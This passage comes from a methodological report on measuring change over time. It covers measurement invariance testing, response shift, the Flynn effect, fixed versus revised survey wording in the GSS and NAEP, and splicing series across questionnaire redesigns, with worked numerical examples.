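Researchers test invariance in steps, each of which adds a requirement to the ones before.

| Level | What must be equal across waves | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The pattern of zero and non-zero loadings, so the same items go with the same construct | No comparison of numbers, only the claim that the items group in the same way |
| Metric | Loadings as well: λᵢ₁ = λᵢ₂ | Comparing associations, such as how strongly trust goes with voting |
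| Scalar | Intercepts as well: τᵢ₁ = τᵢ₂ | Comparing average latent levels |
| Strict | Error variances as well: Var(eᵢ₁) = Var(eᵢ₂) | Comparing the spread of raw scores and the share of people above a cut-off |

Comparing averages over time requires scalar invariance, which means equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. If the intercepts can take any value in the second wave, they can account for any change in the items' averages, and the data then fit a rise in trust, a fall or no change equally well. Wicherts and Dolan wrote *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* (2010) because many researchers believed that equal loadings were enough. They use the IQ scores of minorities to illustrate why intercepts need a separate test.

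When a scale doesn't reach the scalar level, researchers sometimes change their question. *Psychological and Behavioral Pathways from Perceived Teacher Support to School Belonging*, a three-wave study of vocational students, found equal loadings for all its constructs but no consistent support for equal intercepts. The researchers went ahead because they wanted to know how the constructs were related over time, which requires only the metric level. Finding out whether school belonging went up would require the scalar level.

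### Comparing the models

To test a level, researchers fit one model without the new restrictions and one with them. The restricted model can never fit better, so they measure how much worse it fits, usually with the chi-square statistic. This statistic is roughly the gap between the data and the model's predictions, multiplied by the sample size. If the new restrictions are true, the increase in chi-square follows a known distribution, so an unusually large increase is evidence against them.

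Because of that multiplication, a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a big enough sample, so many researchers also look at other fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as the best score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. *The longitudinal relationship between subjective exercise experience and physical exercise* uses common limits, under which a step passes if CFI changes by no more than 0.01, RMSEA by no more than 0.015 and SRMR by no more than 0.03.

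The chi-square test and the change in CFI can disagree. *Development and validation of the Chinese Acceptance Scale for university students (CAS)* reports a test of strict invariance over two waves in which chi-square rose by 84.91 for 20 added restrictions, which clearly rejects invariance. CFI fell by only 0.005, which passes comfortably, and the authors accepted the scale as invariant. But their least restricted model had a mediocre CFI of 0.90, and the small drop from there shows only that the added restrictions did little further harm, not that the model was right.

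Small drops can also add up. In the exercise study, CFI fell by 0.003, 0.003 and 0.005 over the three steps. Each drop was within the limit for a single step, but the total of 0.011 was above it. Because these indices summarise the whole model, they may hardly change when one item in a long questionnaire no longer measures the same thing.

### One item moves

Suppose a survey asks people to rate their trust in four institutions from 0 to 10. Between two waves of the survey, the average latent level of political trust rises from 5 to 5.4, the intercept of the question about courts rises from 1 to 1.5, and nothing else changes.

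| Item | Loading | Intercept, wave 1 | Average, wave 1 | Intercept, wave 2 | Average, wave 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Parties | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Courts | 1.0 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Police | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 6.7 | 0.2 |

The simple average of the four items rises by 0.425. Without the change in the courts item, it would have risen by 0.3.

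Now suppose an analyst estimates the change in the latent level while assuming that all four intercepts stayed the same. If dᵢ is the change in an item's average, the least-squares estimate is

Σλᵢdᵢ / Σλᵢ² = (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6

This is half as much again as the true rise. If the analyst lets the courts item have a new intercept, only the other three items determine the estimate:

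(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4

which is correct.

The analyst's chance of noticing the problem depends heavily on sample size. Equal intercepts impose three net restrictions here (four equalities minus the one latent change the model must now estimate), so the 5% critical value for chi-square is 7.8. If each item has an error variance of 3 and each wave has n new respondents, the expected chi-square is about 3 + 0.025n. With 100 respondents per wave that is 5.5, and the test will usually miss a shift that inflates the trend by half. With 1,000 it is 28, and the test will almost certainly catch it. But if the courts intercept had moved by only 0.05, biasing the estimate by a harmless 0.02, the expected chi-square with 50,000 respondents per wave would still be 15.5. A rejection should therefore be accompanied by an estimate of how much the trend would change.

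### Partial invariance

The model that gives the courts item its own intercept in each wave but keeps the other items' intercepts equal across waves has *partial invariance*. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, and treated full or partial invariance as the basis for a common scale. The items that stay the same keep the scale comparable while the others vary. There should be at least two of them, because a single item would determine the latent change alone, and no other item could be used to check it.

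Partial invariance corrects the estimated latent level but not the simple average, which still includes the courts item. An agency that publishes raw averages would have to drop that item from both waves or publish the latent estimate instead.

The analyst also has to work out which item changed. One common tool is the modification index, which estimates how much chi-square would fall if a particular restriction were lifted. In this example, the courts item would have the largest index. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists this tool along with direct comparison of the items and the alignment method, which is described below.

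But a second account fits the item averages in both waves exactly as well. In this account, the courts item stayed the same and the latent level rose by 0.9, while the intercepts fell by 0.5 for parliament and by 0.25 for parties and police. We prefer the first account because it needs one change instead of three, which is a reasonable presumption, but the data cannot establish it. If a news story had made people more suspicious of parliament, parties and police in ways unrelated to their general trust in politics, the second account could be true.

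An intercept can move even when the meaning of the question stays the same. For example, the courts may have become better at their job, so people trust them more without trusting politics more. Meredith gives a real example from 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all around 53 years old. The sexes differed on a general-knowledge test by more than their underlying abilities could explain. He attributed the unexplained difference to the men's better education, not to the test meaning something different to men and women.

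### Reading the type of change from the model

*Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Oort, 2005) matches the model's parameters to the kinds of response shift in the previous section. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains the method with a hypothetical group of cancer patients who answer nine questions, three each on physical, mental and social health, before and after chemotherapy.

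1. The researchers find a model that fits at both dates, with three latent variables and the same items attached to each.
2. They require all nine loadings and all nine intercepts to be equal across the two dates. If the fit doesn't get noticeably worse, they conclude that there is no sign of response shift.
3. If it does, they look for the parameters responsible. A loading that goes from zero to non-zero, or the reverse, indicates reconceptualization. A loading that changes in size indicates reprioritization, and a changed intercept indicates recalibration.
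4. With those parameters free to differ, they compare the averages of the latent variables. Any difference left is what Oort calls true change.

For example, reconceptualization would occur if the question about work relations started to load on physical health after treatment, perhaps because patients now think of work as something their bodies may not allow. If patients report less nausea than before at the same level of physical health, they may have become used to it, which would be recalibration. Oort's original method also treated a change in an item's error variance as a kind of recalibration that affects patients unevenly. Verdam and colleagues leave this out because it does not affect the average latent level.

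The model also splits the change in any item's average into three parts:

change = (τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) × θ̄₂ + λ₁ × (θ̄₂ − θ̄₁)

where θ̄ is the average latent level. For the courts item above, this gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the moved intercept.

I would treat the labels in step 3 as suggestions. A new anti-nausea drug would lower the intercept of the nausea question just as habituation would, even though the patients' standards had not changed. When a loading changes, the change in the intercept also depends on which latent level the researcher calls zero. Take the item from the first section whose loading rose from 0.8 to 0.9 while its intercept stayed at 2. If the researcher puts zero at what used to be level 5, the intercepts become 6.0 and 6.5. The same data that showed only reprioritization now show recalibration too.

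The method also assumes that the latent level causes the answers, as general health might affect both pain and fatigue. Psychologists call such items *reflective*, and *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* notes that Oort's procedure requires them. The components of the hypothetical patient's quality of life in the previous section were not reflective, because they made up the construct. Their weights are not loadings, so a change in a loading would not directly show that she had come to value her family more.

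### A drift shared by every item

All these tests compare items with one another, so they provably cannot detect a change that affects every item in the same way.

Suppose nobody's latent level changes between two waves, but every item's intercept rises in proportion to its loading, by cλᵢ. The score on item i in the second wave is then

yᵢ = (τᵢ + cλᵢ) + λᵢθ + eᵢ

Taking λᵢ outside the brackets gives

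yᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ(θ + c) + eᵢ

This is the score that would have resulted if the intercepts had stayed the same and everyone's latent level had risen by c. This holds for every person and every item, so the two cases produce the same distribution of answers, and no statistic computed from the answers can distinguish them, however many people respond. Following the same people over time doesn't help either, because each person's answers change in the same way in both cases.

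If c = 0.4 in the trust example, the intercepts rise by 0.4 for parliament and courts and by 0.2 for parties and police. The item averages become 5.4, 4.7, 6.4 and 6.7, which is what a real rise in trust from 5 to 5.4 would have produced. The scale would pass the scalar test perfectly, and the analyst would wrongly report that trust had risen.

The same argument applies to loadings. If every loading becomes k times as large, the data look as if the differences between people's latent levels had grown by that factor. So when respondents start to apply a new standard a + bθ to the whole construct (the beta change of the previous section), the shift appears in the model as a real change in the construct's level and spread.

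Most of a drift can go unnoticed even if the proportions aren't exact. Suppose all four trust items rise by 0.3, regardless of loading, because "trust" has come to sound like a weaker word. The least-squares estimate attributes this to a rise of 0.36 in the latent level. This leaves only small discrepancies, with predictions 0.06 too high for two items and 0.12 too low for the other two. If the loadings were equal, there would be no discrepancy. A similar shift across all items is a realistic worry because questionnaires often use the same key word and answer scale throughout.

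In a related result, Meredith proved that bias that increases the spread of the item-specific part of a score in one group can be indistinguishable from a natural difference in how much the groups vary. A scale with this bias can still pass the test for equal loadings and intercepts.

Resolving the ambiguity takes evidence from outside the scale:

- **A measure that doesn't depend on respondents' judgement.** The six-minute walk from the previous section is an example, as long as walking distance is still an equally good sign of physical function.
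- **Fixed cases.** Researchers can ask people in each wave to rate the same short description of a hypothetical person. If the ratings of an unchanged case go up, the scale has moved, provided that people judge the case as they judge themselves.
- **Old material.** An exam board can have today's examiners re-mark scripts from 1995. If they give higher marks than the original examiners did, marking has become more lenient.
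- **Interviews about meaning.** Researchers can ask respondents what they took a question to be about. This reveals a change only if somebody asked in the earlier wave too.

A fifth trust question would not be enough, because it could drift along with the other four. Outside evidence is useful only if knowledge of the subject gives researchers reason to think it hasn't drifted too. When a survey has only one question about a construct, as with the headline forecast for high-level machine intelligence, researchers can't even test for uneven drift.

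### Rising IQ scores

Over the twentieth century, people in many countries scored higher and higher on intelligence tests, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Psychologists have long argued about whether later generations were more intelligent or just better at the tests. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues treated this as a question about invariance, comparing generations instead of waves.

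Wicherts and colleagues (2004) used five data sets. Three came from Dutch tests: the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (1967 to 1999), the Differential Aptitude Test (1984 to 1995), and a children's test called the RAKIT (1982 to 1993). The other two were reanalyses of results published by Must and colleagues (2003) and Teasdale and Owen (2000). Each test consists of several subtests, which are treated as items. If the tests were invariant, people from different generations with the same underlying abilities would have the same expected score on every subtest, and a rise in those abilities could account for the gains in scores between generations.

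The data clearly contradicted this. Some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people of one generation scored higher than equally able people of another, by the same amount at every level of ability. In other words, the intercepts of these subtests had moved. Comparing total scores therefore mixes changes in the underlying abilities with changes specific to certain subtests.

This is good evidence that the rise was not entirely a rise in intelligence, but weaker evidence about what else happened. Schools may have taught a particular skill better, which would be a real improvement, or people may have learned a trick that helps with one kind of question. Either would change an intercept. The results also don't show that the gains on the remaining subtests were gains in ability. If growing familiarity with tests had raised scores on every subtest in proportion to its loading, the effect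 would have looked like a real increase in this analysis.

### How much invariance is enough

Researchers disagree about whether comparisons require strict invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing constructs, including when the same people answer at different times. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires it. If scores contain more random error in one group, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of scoring above the cutoff. Critics commonly object that real data seldom meet this standard and that many comparisons don't need it.

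I think whether the error variance must stay equal over time depends on which number the researchers publish. A trend in average latent levels needs only equal loadings and intercepts, because error that averages zero has no effect on an average. A trend in the share of people who reach a cut-off also needs equal error variance. Suppose a group of people have an expected score of 6 on a depression questionnaire, and a score of 10 or more counts as probable depression. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 2.3% of them will reach the cut-off. If the standard deviation grows to 4, about 15.9% will, so the reported rate will be about seven times as high although nobody has become more depressed.

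A broader version of the objection also applies at the scalar level. Two intercepts measured years apart are almost never exactly equal, so a large enough sample will reject equality for practically any scale. The bias in the trend depends on the size and direction of the shifts. In the four-item example, shifts of +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1 would bias the estimated latent change by 0.04 because they partly cancel, while four shifts of +0.1 would bias it by 0.12.

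Statisticians responded with methods that require only approximate equality. In a Bayesian version, the researcher starts by assuming that each difference between waves is probably close to zero, for instance that it comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The data can then move the estimate away from zero. This lets researchers accept small differences and still detect large ones.

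The *alignment method*, which Asparouhov and Muthén published in 2014, begins with a model that has the same structure in each group but separate loadings and intercepts. It then chooses the latent averages and variances so that most items have almost no difference between groups and a few have large ones. To do this, it gives each difference a penalty roughly equal to the square root of its size, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several moderate ones. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* applies the method to an eight-item depression questionnaire.

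In the trust example, if the latent level rose by 0.4, only the courts item differs, by 0.5, and the penalty is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. If it rose by 0.6, as the model with equal intercepts estimated, the differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the penalties add up to about 1.63. If it rose by 0.9, the penalties add up to about 1.71. Alignment therefore estimates the rise as 0.4, and the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which item to free.

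That answer is right because three of the four items did stay the same. If those three had drifted together and only the courts item had stayed the same, the method would have treated the three as stable and the courts item as the one that changed. If all four had drifted in proportion to their loadings, there would have been no differences to penalise, and the method would have reported the whole drift as a change in trust.

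## Keeping the wording fixed

The tests in the previous section can't catch every drift, so most long-running surveys rely on a simpler precaution and ask the same question in the same way every time. Smith (2005) made this the first law in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*: "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." Tom W. Smith was for many years a principal investigator of the General Social Survey (GSS), which has asked American adults about their lives and opinions since 1972.

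The argument for the law goes like this:

1. If the people and the measure both change between two waves, the scores can't show how much each contributed to the difference.
2. If the measure stays the same, it contributes nothing to the difference.
3. So researchers who want to know how people have changed should repeat the measure exactly.

The first step follows from the arithmetic at the start of this report. The second is doubtful, because repeating a question word for word does not control how people understand it. A defender of the law can reply that if understanding may drift anyway, changing the wording only adds another unknown.

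For Smith, "the measure" includes the response options, the interviewers' instructions, the order of the questions and the coding of the answers, as well as the wording. In one of his examples, answers to an open-ended question in Detroit seemed to have shifted a lot between 1955 and 1971, but the differences disappeared when the 1971 coders recoded the 1955 answers. The General Social Survey's *Changes in Question Wording, Response Categories, and Format* records a similar problem with question order. A question about feeling close to a powerful spiritual force was originally asked with four others on paranormal experiences. When it was asked alone in 1983, the answers were notably different. They returned to their earlier level the next year, when the whole set was restored.

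### The 1986 reading scores

A more damaging example comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. Its 1986 reading test showed steep falls since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) explained why NAEP's staff did not believe the results. The 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did scores in other subjects, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall on their own tests. The staff also considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the children, but this did not lead to an explanation.

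Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the many changes in how NAEP had run the test, but they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that a government panel suspected two of them. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more background questions. One panelist, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought instead that the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

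To check whether the 1986 test had itself lowered scores, NAEP gave the 1984 test to one group of pupils in 1988 and the 1986 test to a comparable group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average had fallen from 290 in 1984 to 280 in 1986, and that in 1988 pupils averaged 290 on the 1984 test and 282 on the 1986 test. Reading ability can't explain a gap between comparable pupils in the same year, so the 1986 test must have lowered scores by 8 points. Adding those points back to the 1986 average gives 288, which leaves a real fall of 2 points. This calculation assumes that the 1986 test lowered scores by the same amount in 1986 as in 1988.

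The results appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The researchers concluded that the steep fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Chall was right that there had been some decline, but a dip that disappears within two years is hard to blame on the loss of phonics. The experiment revealed less about which change caused the fall, because it compared two whole versions and so measured only the combined effect of the changes. The researchers admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend.

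NAEP then split its testing in two, as Kolen describes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main test could change with the curriculum, while a separate long-term trend test kept the old booklets and procedures. Following the first law this way was expensive, but the episode had shown that the effect of a new context could be much larger than the changes in reading NAEP was trying to detect.

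### One missing word

In 1988 the GSS began asking people whether they agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". From 2006 to 2018 the word "should" was missing. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, reports that the omission was apparently accidental and that the survey's principal investigator Jeremy Freese discovered it in 2020.

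Without "should", the sentence describes the law. In 2006, when almost no state allowed same-sex marriage, a supporter could truthfully disagree that couples *have* the right to marry. After the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015, an opponent could truthfully agree. The mistake may therefore have lowered apparent support at first and raised it later, making opinion seem to change faster than it did. In the years with the faulty wording, approval rose 2.68 percentage points a year, compared with 1.67 for the original wording from 1988 to 2022. Part of that gap may be real, though, because support could have grown fastest in the years when "should" was missing.

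The size of the wording effect is hard to estimate. Approval was 67.6% in 2018 with the faulty wording and 64.4% in 2021 with the correct wording. But the survey switched from mostly face-to-face interviews to web and telephone during the pandemic, so the 3.2-point drop combines the effects of wording and survey method with any change in opinion.

Rosenfeld had earlier combined both wordings and found a rise of 1.88 points a year through 2018. When he used only the original wording and added data through 2022, he got 1.67. At least part of that difference comes from the longer period, because the total rise was almost the same in both calculations, at 56.4 and 55.7 points, but the corrected series spreads it over four more years. His main conclusion still holds, since the average change for 504 attitudes in the survey was only 0.34 points a year.

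A *split ballot* gives random parts of the sample different wordings in the same wave. It would have isolated the effect of the missing word, but nobody could have planned one because the change had gone unnoticed.

The faulty question is also evidence against the second step of the argument for fixed wording. The question's wording stayed the same from 2006 to 2018, but a "yes" no longer showed the same thing about a person's opinion once the law changed.

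### When the same words stop working

Smith's second law is meant for such cases: "When constant measures produce non-constant measurement, change the measure to measure change." His examples involve several kinds of change.

| Question | What changed | Problem with the old wording |
|---|---|---|
| A 1930s plan to pay couples over 65 $200 a month | The value of a dollar | A generous pension now sounds miserly |
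| Questions about "Negroes" | The accepted name for a group | People may react to the outdated word |
| Which city has the "gayest night life" (1954) | The usual meaning of a word | People would answer a different question |
| Whether the US will "fight in another war" within ten years (1946–1950) | The kind of war people had in mind | After the Korean War began, it was unclear whether a smaller war counted |
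| Spending to "halt the rising crime rate" | A fact stated in the question | Crime did not rise in most of the 15 years before 2005 |
| Getting national news from a newspaper or the radio (1937) | The available options | The choices leave out television and the internet |
| Support for racial integration | The answers | Too many people now give the same answer |

Only the questions about night life and war clearly show construct drift. The war question fits the first law poorly, because researchers had to change its words to keep its meaning. After the Korean War broke out, they asked about a "world war", which is what people had taken "war" to mean in 1946.

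Researchers can adjust the dollar amount for inflation, but this may change how generous it seems. If prices have risen tenfold and incomes twentyfold, $200 becomes $2,000, which buys as much as before but seems half as generous compared with what people earn. The researchers have to decide whether their question was about purchasing power or generosity, which the original wording didn't need to specify.

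The crime question has a different problem, because it asks about halting a rise in crime. Someone who thinks crime is falling may still want more police, so the answer mixes an opinion about spending with a belief about crime. In 1984 the GSS began split-ballot experiments on its spending questions, which let it try other wordings while continuing the old series.

A survey question that almost everyone answers the same way is like a saturated benchmark. If 97% of people already support integration, the figure can rise by only 3 more points, and the question reveals little about how the supporters differ. This can happen even if the question's meaning is stable, and the old results remain valid.

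Knowledge tests have the same trouble with fixed wording. Kolen cites an acid rain question that NAEP used in its science tests from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science. The previous section's methods might detect this change, since only one question was affected.

Smith expects the first law to be enough in the vast majority of circumstances, provided that researchers choose standard words and avoid slang. His evidence is that six of ten basic background questions in the GSS did not change between 1972 and 2004. This supports his view for facts such as age and household size, but it is weak evidence about opinions, where the terms of the debate can change. One of the six, marital status, also became less useful as more couples lived together without marrying. It no longer showed who had a partner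 at home, so the survey needed a separate question about cohabitation.

### Testing new wording before adopting it

When planning its 2020 survey, the GSS board worried that gendered wording would lead some people to skip questions. The affected items included long-running questions about whether various unpopular people should be free to make a speech, teach in a college or have a book in the public library. *An Experiment on Gender-Neutral Wording Changes for the Free Expression Items* (Morgan, 2024) reports on the split ballots that followed in 2021 and 2022. A random half of the sample got the old wording, such as "a man who admits he is a Communist", while the other half got "a self-identified Communist", with "this person" in place of "he".

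In 2021 the differences in the share of tolerant answers ranged from −3.9 to +3.4 percentage points across 18 comparisons. The largest fall was on whether a racist should be allowed to teach, a question worded the same way in both halves. Only the question before it differed. The fall could be a context effect, but it could also be due to chance.

The differences also varied from year to year. The new wording lowered measured tolerance for a speech by a Communist by 3.7 points in 2021 but raised it by 0.4 points in 2022. For a speech by an Islamic religious leader who preaches hatred of the United States, it lowered measured tolerance by 0.6 points in 2021 and 6.3 points in 2022. Morgan concluded that the effects were small and had no consistent pattern. He recommended making the new wording standard from 2026 unless the 2024 survey gave surprising results.

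That is a reasonable decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the new wording leaves the trend unaffected. Combining the two results for a Communist's speech, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of −2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6.5 to +1.3. Tolerance of such a speech rose by about 0.5 points a year from 2008 to 2018. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a 5-point drop, enough to hide ten years of that increase. Any trend that combines the old and new answers should account for this uncertainty.

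### An old scale in a new debate

The GSS's questions on abortion raise a different issue, because their words still make sense but the political argument has moved elsewhere. The sociologist Alice Rossi wrote the original six in 1965. They ask whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in each of six circumstances:

- her health is in danger
- she became pregnant through rape
- the baby is likely to have a serious defect
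- she is too poor for another child
- she is unmarried and does not want to marry the father
- she wants no more children

Researchers count the "yes" answers to get a score from 0 to 6.

Cowan, Hout and Perrett (2021), in *Updating A Time-Series of Survey Questions*, point out that American politicians later argued less about whether abortion should be legal and more about access, including waiting periods and insurance coverage. They also found a ceiling effect, with about 40% of Americans giving the maximum score for over forty years. The average stayed between 3.6 and 4.2, but people at the maximum could have become more supportive without changing it, because they had no higher score to give.

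To write better questions, Cowan and colleagues asked nine abortion experts from different sides of the debate which topics would matter over the next decade. Five survey experts turned their suggestions into questions, and the team tested 20 of them in a pilot survey. The 2018 GSS kept the old questions and added nine of the new ones, on topics such as morality, state law, insurance and whether respondents would help a friend or relative get an abortion.

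The new questions measured much the same attitude as the old ones. The new question on legality had a correlation of 0.78 with Rossi's scale, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 87% of the variation that all the questions shared, although the team had expected several dimensions. This suggests that the terms of debate had changed without splitting abortion opinion into separate constructs. The new questions helped most at the top of the scale, where willingness to help pay for an abortion distinguished between people who had the same score on Rossi's scale.

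Cowan and colleagues also tested how well each set of questions predicted which party people identified with. On a seven-point scale from strong Republican to strong Democrat, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the Rossi questions were, on average, 0.58 points closer to the Democratic end. Once the model included the new questions, the Rossi score added almost nothing. This shows that the new questions predict party identification better in 2018, but not that they measure a trend since 1972 better. If the parties now fight over access, questions about access should predict party well, however people's views on legality have changed.

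The team proposed a third law: "When the terms of debate change, change the questions to include new terms." Including new terms means adding questions, which can fill the gaps in an old scale without replacing it but make the questionnaire longer.

### When to give up a fixed question

Some signs that a question is no longer useful are easy to check: it states something false, it refers to something that no longer exists, nearly everyone gives the same answer, more people skip it, or its relation to other questions on the topic has changed. Smith considers shifts in language harder to judge, and detecting them may take the interviews about meaning mentioned in the previous section. Wanting a neater question is not a good reason to change the wording. American surveys asked about voting for a woman for president ten times between 1936 and 1972, with five different wordings, which made a simple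 trend needlessly hard to follow.

Keeping a question too long can also cause problems. Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, argues that a test with an outdated definition of its subject can miss real progress. If schools teach more mathematical reasoning and a test still rewards mostly routine calculation, pupils may improve a great deal without scoring higher. Shepard therefore recommends small, frequent revisions instead of decades without change followed by a complete break. Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, goes further, saying that a design that keeps linking new tests to one fixed set of old questions is "destined to break". He would replace questions gradually and try to keep scores comparable within any period of four to eight years.

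Their approach makes recent comparisons more useful but weakens the longest ones. A series that is comparable over every eight-year period may still measure something different after fifty years. NAEP's long-term trend test remains valuable for that reason. In June 2026 the education news site K-12 Dive reported the test's finding that 13-year-olds read no better, on average, than in 1971. The main test could not support that comparison, because its reading series starts in 1992. But the long-term trend can't show whether the older standard still covers what people now want from a good reader.

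Waiting too long to replace a question can also make it impossible to connect the new version with the old series, because people have to answer both versions while both still make sense. When the census changed its occupational classification, the GSS coded jobs under both the old and new systems from 1988 to 1990. Researchers could hardly create a similar overlap now for a 1940s question about racially integrated streetcars, since most Americans today have never ridden a streetcar.

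## Changing the instrument and joining the two series

The GSS's three years of double-coded jobs let it adopt the new census classification without stranding its earlier data. Smith, whose second law permits such changes, attaches a condition: "One should never simply delete the old and add the new measures." The alternative is to treat a questionnaire or test as something that has versions:

1. The researchers number each version and keep its exact wording, instructions and scoring rules with the data.
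2. They run the old and new versions in the same period, on the same people or comparable ones.
3. They estimate the difference between the two sets of results, along with its standard error.
4. They publish both series as collected and the adjustment beside them, so that anyone can remove it or try another.

A *splice* joins two series using an adjustment estimated from such an overlap. The same steps apply when the makers of an AI evaluation revise its tasks, as METR has done. The first step is useful even though it sounds trivial. A routine comparison of stored texts would have caught the missing "should" in the GSS's marriage question years before 2020.

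### Three ways to run two versions at once

A split ballot, which the GSS uses for its spending questions, compares groups that are alike on average, but each version gets only part of the sample. *Bridging a Survey Redesign Using Multiple Imputation* (Rothbaum, 2015) describes a US survey of household income that in 2014 gave nearly 70% of its sample the traditional questionnaire and 30% a redesigned one. That split makes the standard error of the gap between the two versions' results only 9% larger than an even split would. But the standard error for the first year of the new series is about 1.8 times what the full sample would have given.

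With parallel samples, a separate survey uses the new version while the main survey keeps the old one. The main series stays intact, and the new version can differ in any way, including how interviewers record answers. The risk is that the two surveys also differ in ways nobody intended.

Coding the same answers under both the old and new codes is the most precise design, because it compares the same people. Suppose the old codes put 30% of 2,000 workers in the professions, and the new codes move 4% of the sample in and 2% out, for a total of 32%. The standard error of that 2-point gap is about 0.5 points. A split ballot that used each set of codes on 1,000 workers would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, too large to detect the gap reliably. Double coding works only when the change is in how researchers classify answers, because it can't show how people would have answered a different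 question. No adjustment is needed when the new codes can be combined to reproduce the old ones, as with the GSS's newer, finer codes for religion.

### Two formulas for a splice

Let O and N be the average results from the old and new versions during the overlap. The gap is d = N − O and the ratio is r = N / O. An old result Yₜ can then go onto the new basis in two ways:

additive: Yₜ* = Yₜ + d

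proportional: Yₜ* = r × Yₜ

Suppose the old questionnaire finds 5% unemployment in the overlap year and the new one finds 6%, so d = 1 and r = 1.2. An earlier year at 10% becomes 11% with the additive splice and 12% with the proportional one, so the fall in unemployment by the overlap year is either 5 or 6 points. The additive splice preserves every change in the old series in percentage points, while the proportional splice preserves every percentage change.

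The overlap data cannot show whether the additive or the proportional splice is right, because both fit a single level perfectly. The choice requires knowing what the new version does. The additive splice is correct if the new version picks up a fixed number of people whom the old one always missed, and the proportional splice is correct if it picks up, for example, one more person for every five the old one found. At the extremes, adding a negative gap can push a small percentage below zero, and multiplying can push a large one above 100.

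### How link errors accumulate

The gap d is an estimate, and its uncertainty is the *link error*. If a series has gone through k changes of version, each joined by an additive splice, the change between the first wave and the last is

change = Y_last − Y_first − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

and, if the errors are independent, its standard error is

SE = √[SE(Y_first)² + SE(Y_last)² + SE(d₁)² + … + SE(dₖ)²]

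For proportional splices the same formulas apply to logarithms.

In a hypothetical survey, support for a policy really rises by 4 points over twenty years. The first and last waves each have a standard error of 1 point, which takes about 2,500 respondents per wave when support is near 50%. If both waves use the same version, the standard error of the change is √2 ≈ 1.4 points. If the estimated change is exactly 4 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.8, so the rise is clear.

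Now suppose the researchers revised the question four times, each time with a split ballot of about 2,200 people per version. Each link then has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the standard error of the change is √(1 + 1 + 4 × 2.25) ≈ 3.3. The interval runs from −2.5 to 10.5, so the same rise is no longer distinguishable from a fall. Bigger samples in the first and last waves would hardly help, because even if those waves had no error, the standard error would be 3. Quadrupling every split-ballot sample would halve the link errors, but the interval would still just include zero.

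Biases that the links share are worse, because they add up instead of partly cancelling, and larger samples don't reduce them. If interviewers always take more care with the new version and this adds 1 point to each estimated gap, the trend is off by 4 points after four links.

Haertel (2016) raises the problem for NAEP in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*. NAEP calls its overlaps bridge studies, and the group that takes the old version is often much smaller than a normal sample. Haertel notes that the errors from successive bridges accumulate. NAEP prefers to absorb small adjustments into the formula that produces its reported scores, which gives readers one continuous line but hides the joins.

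### The 1994 unemployment questions

The US Current Population Survey (CPS), which supplies the official unemployment rate, switched to a new questionnaire in January 1994 after eight years of preparation. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, explain why the old one, last thoroughly revised in 1967, needed replacing. Interviewers began by asking what the person had mostly been doing last week, and they worded the question according to how the person appeared. Someone who seemed to be a homemaker was asked about "keeping house or something else", and most other adults about "working or something else". A woman with a few hours of paid work could easily conclude that she wasn't being asked about it.

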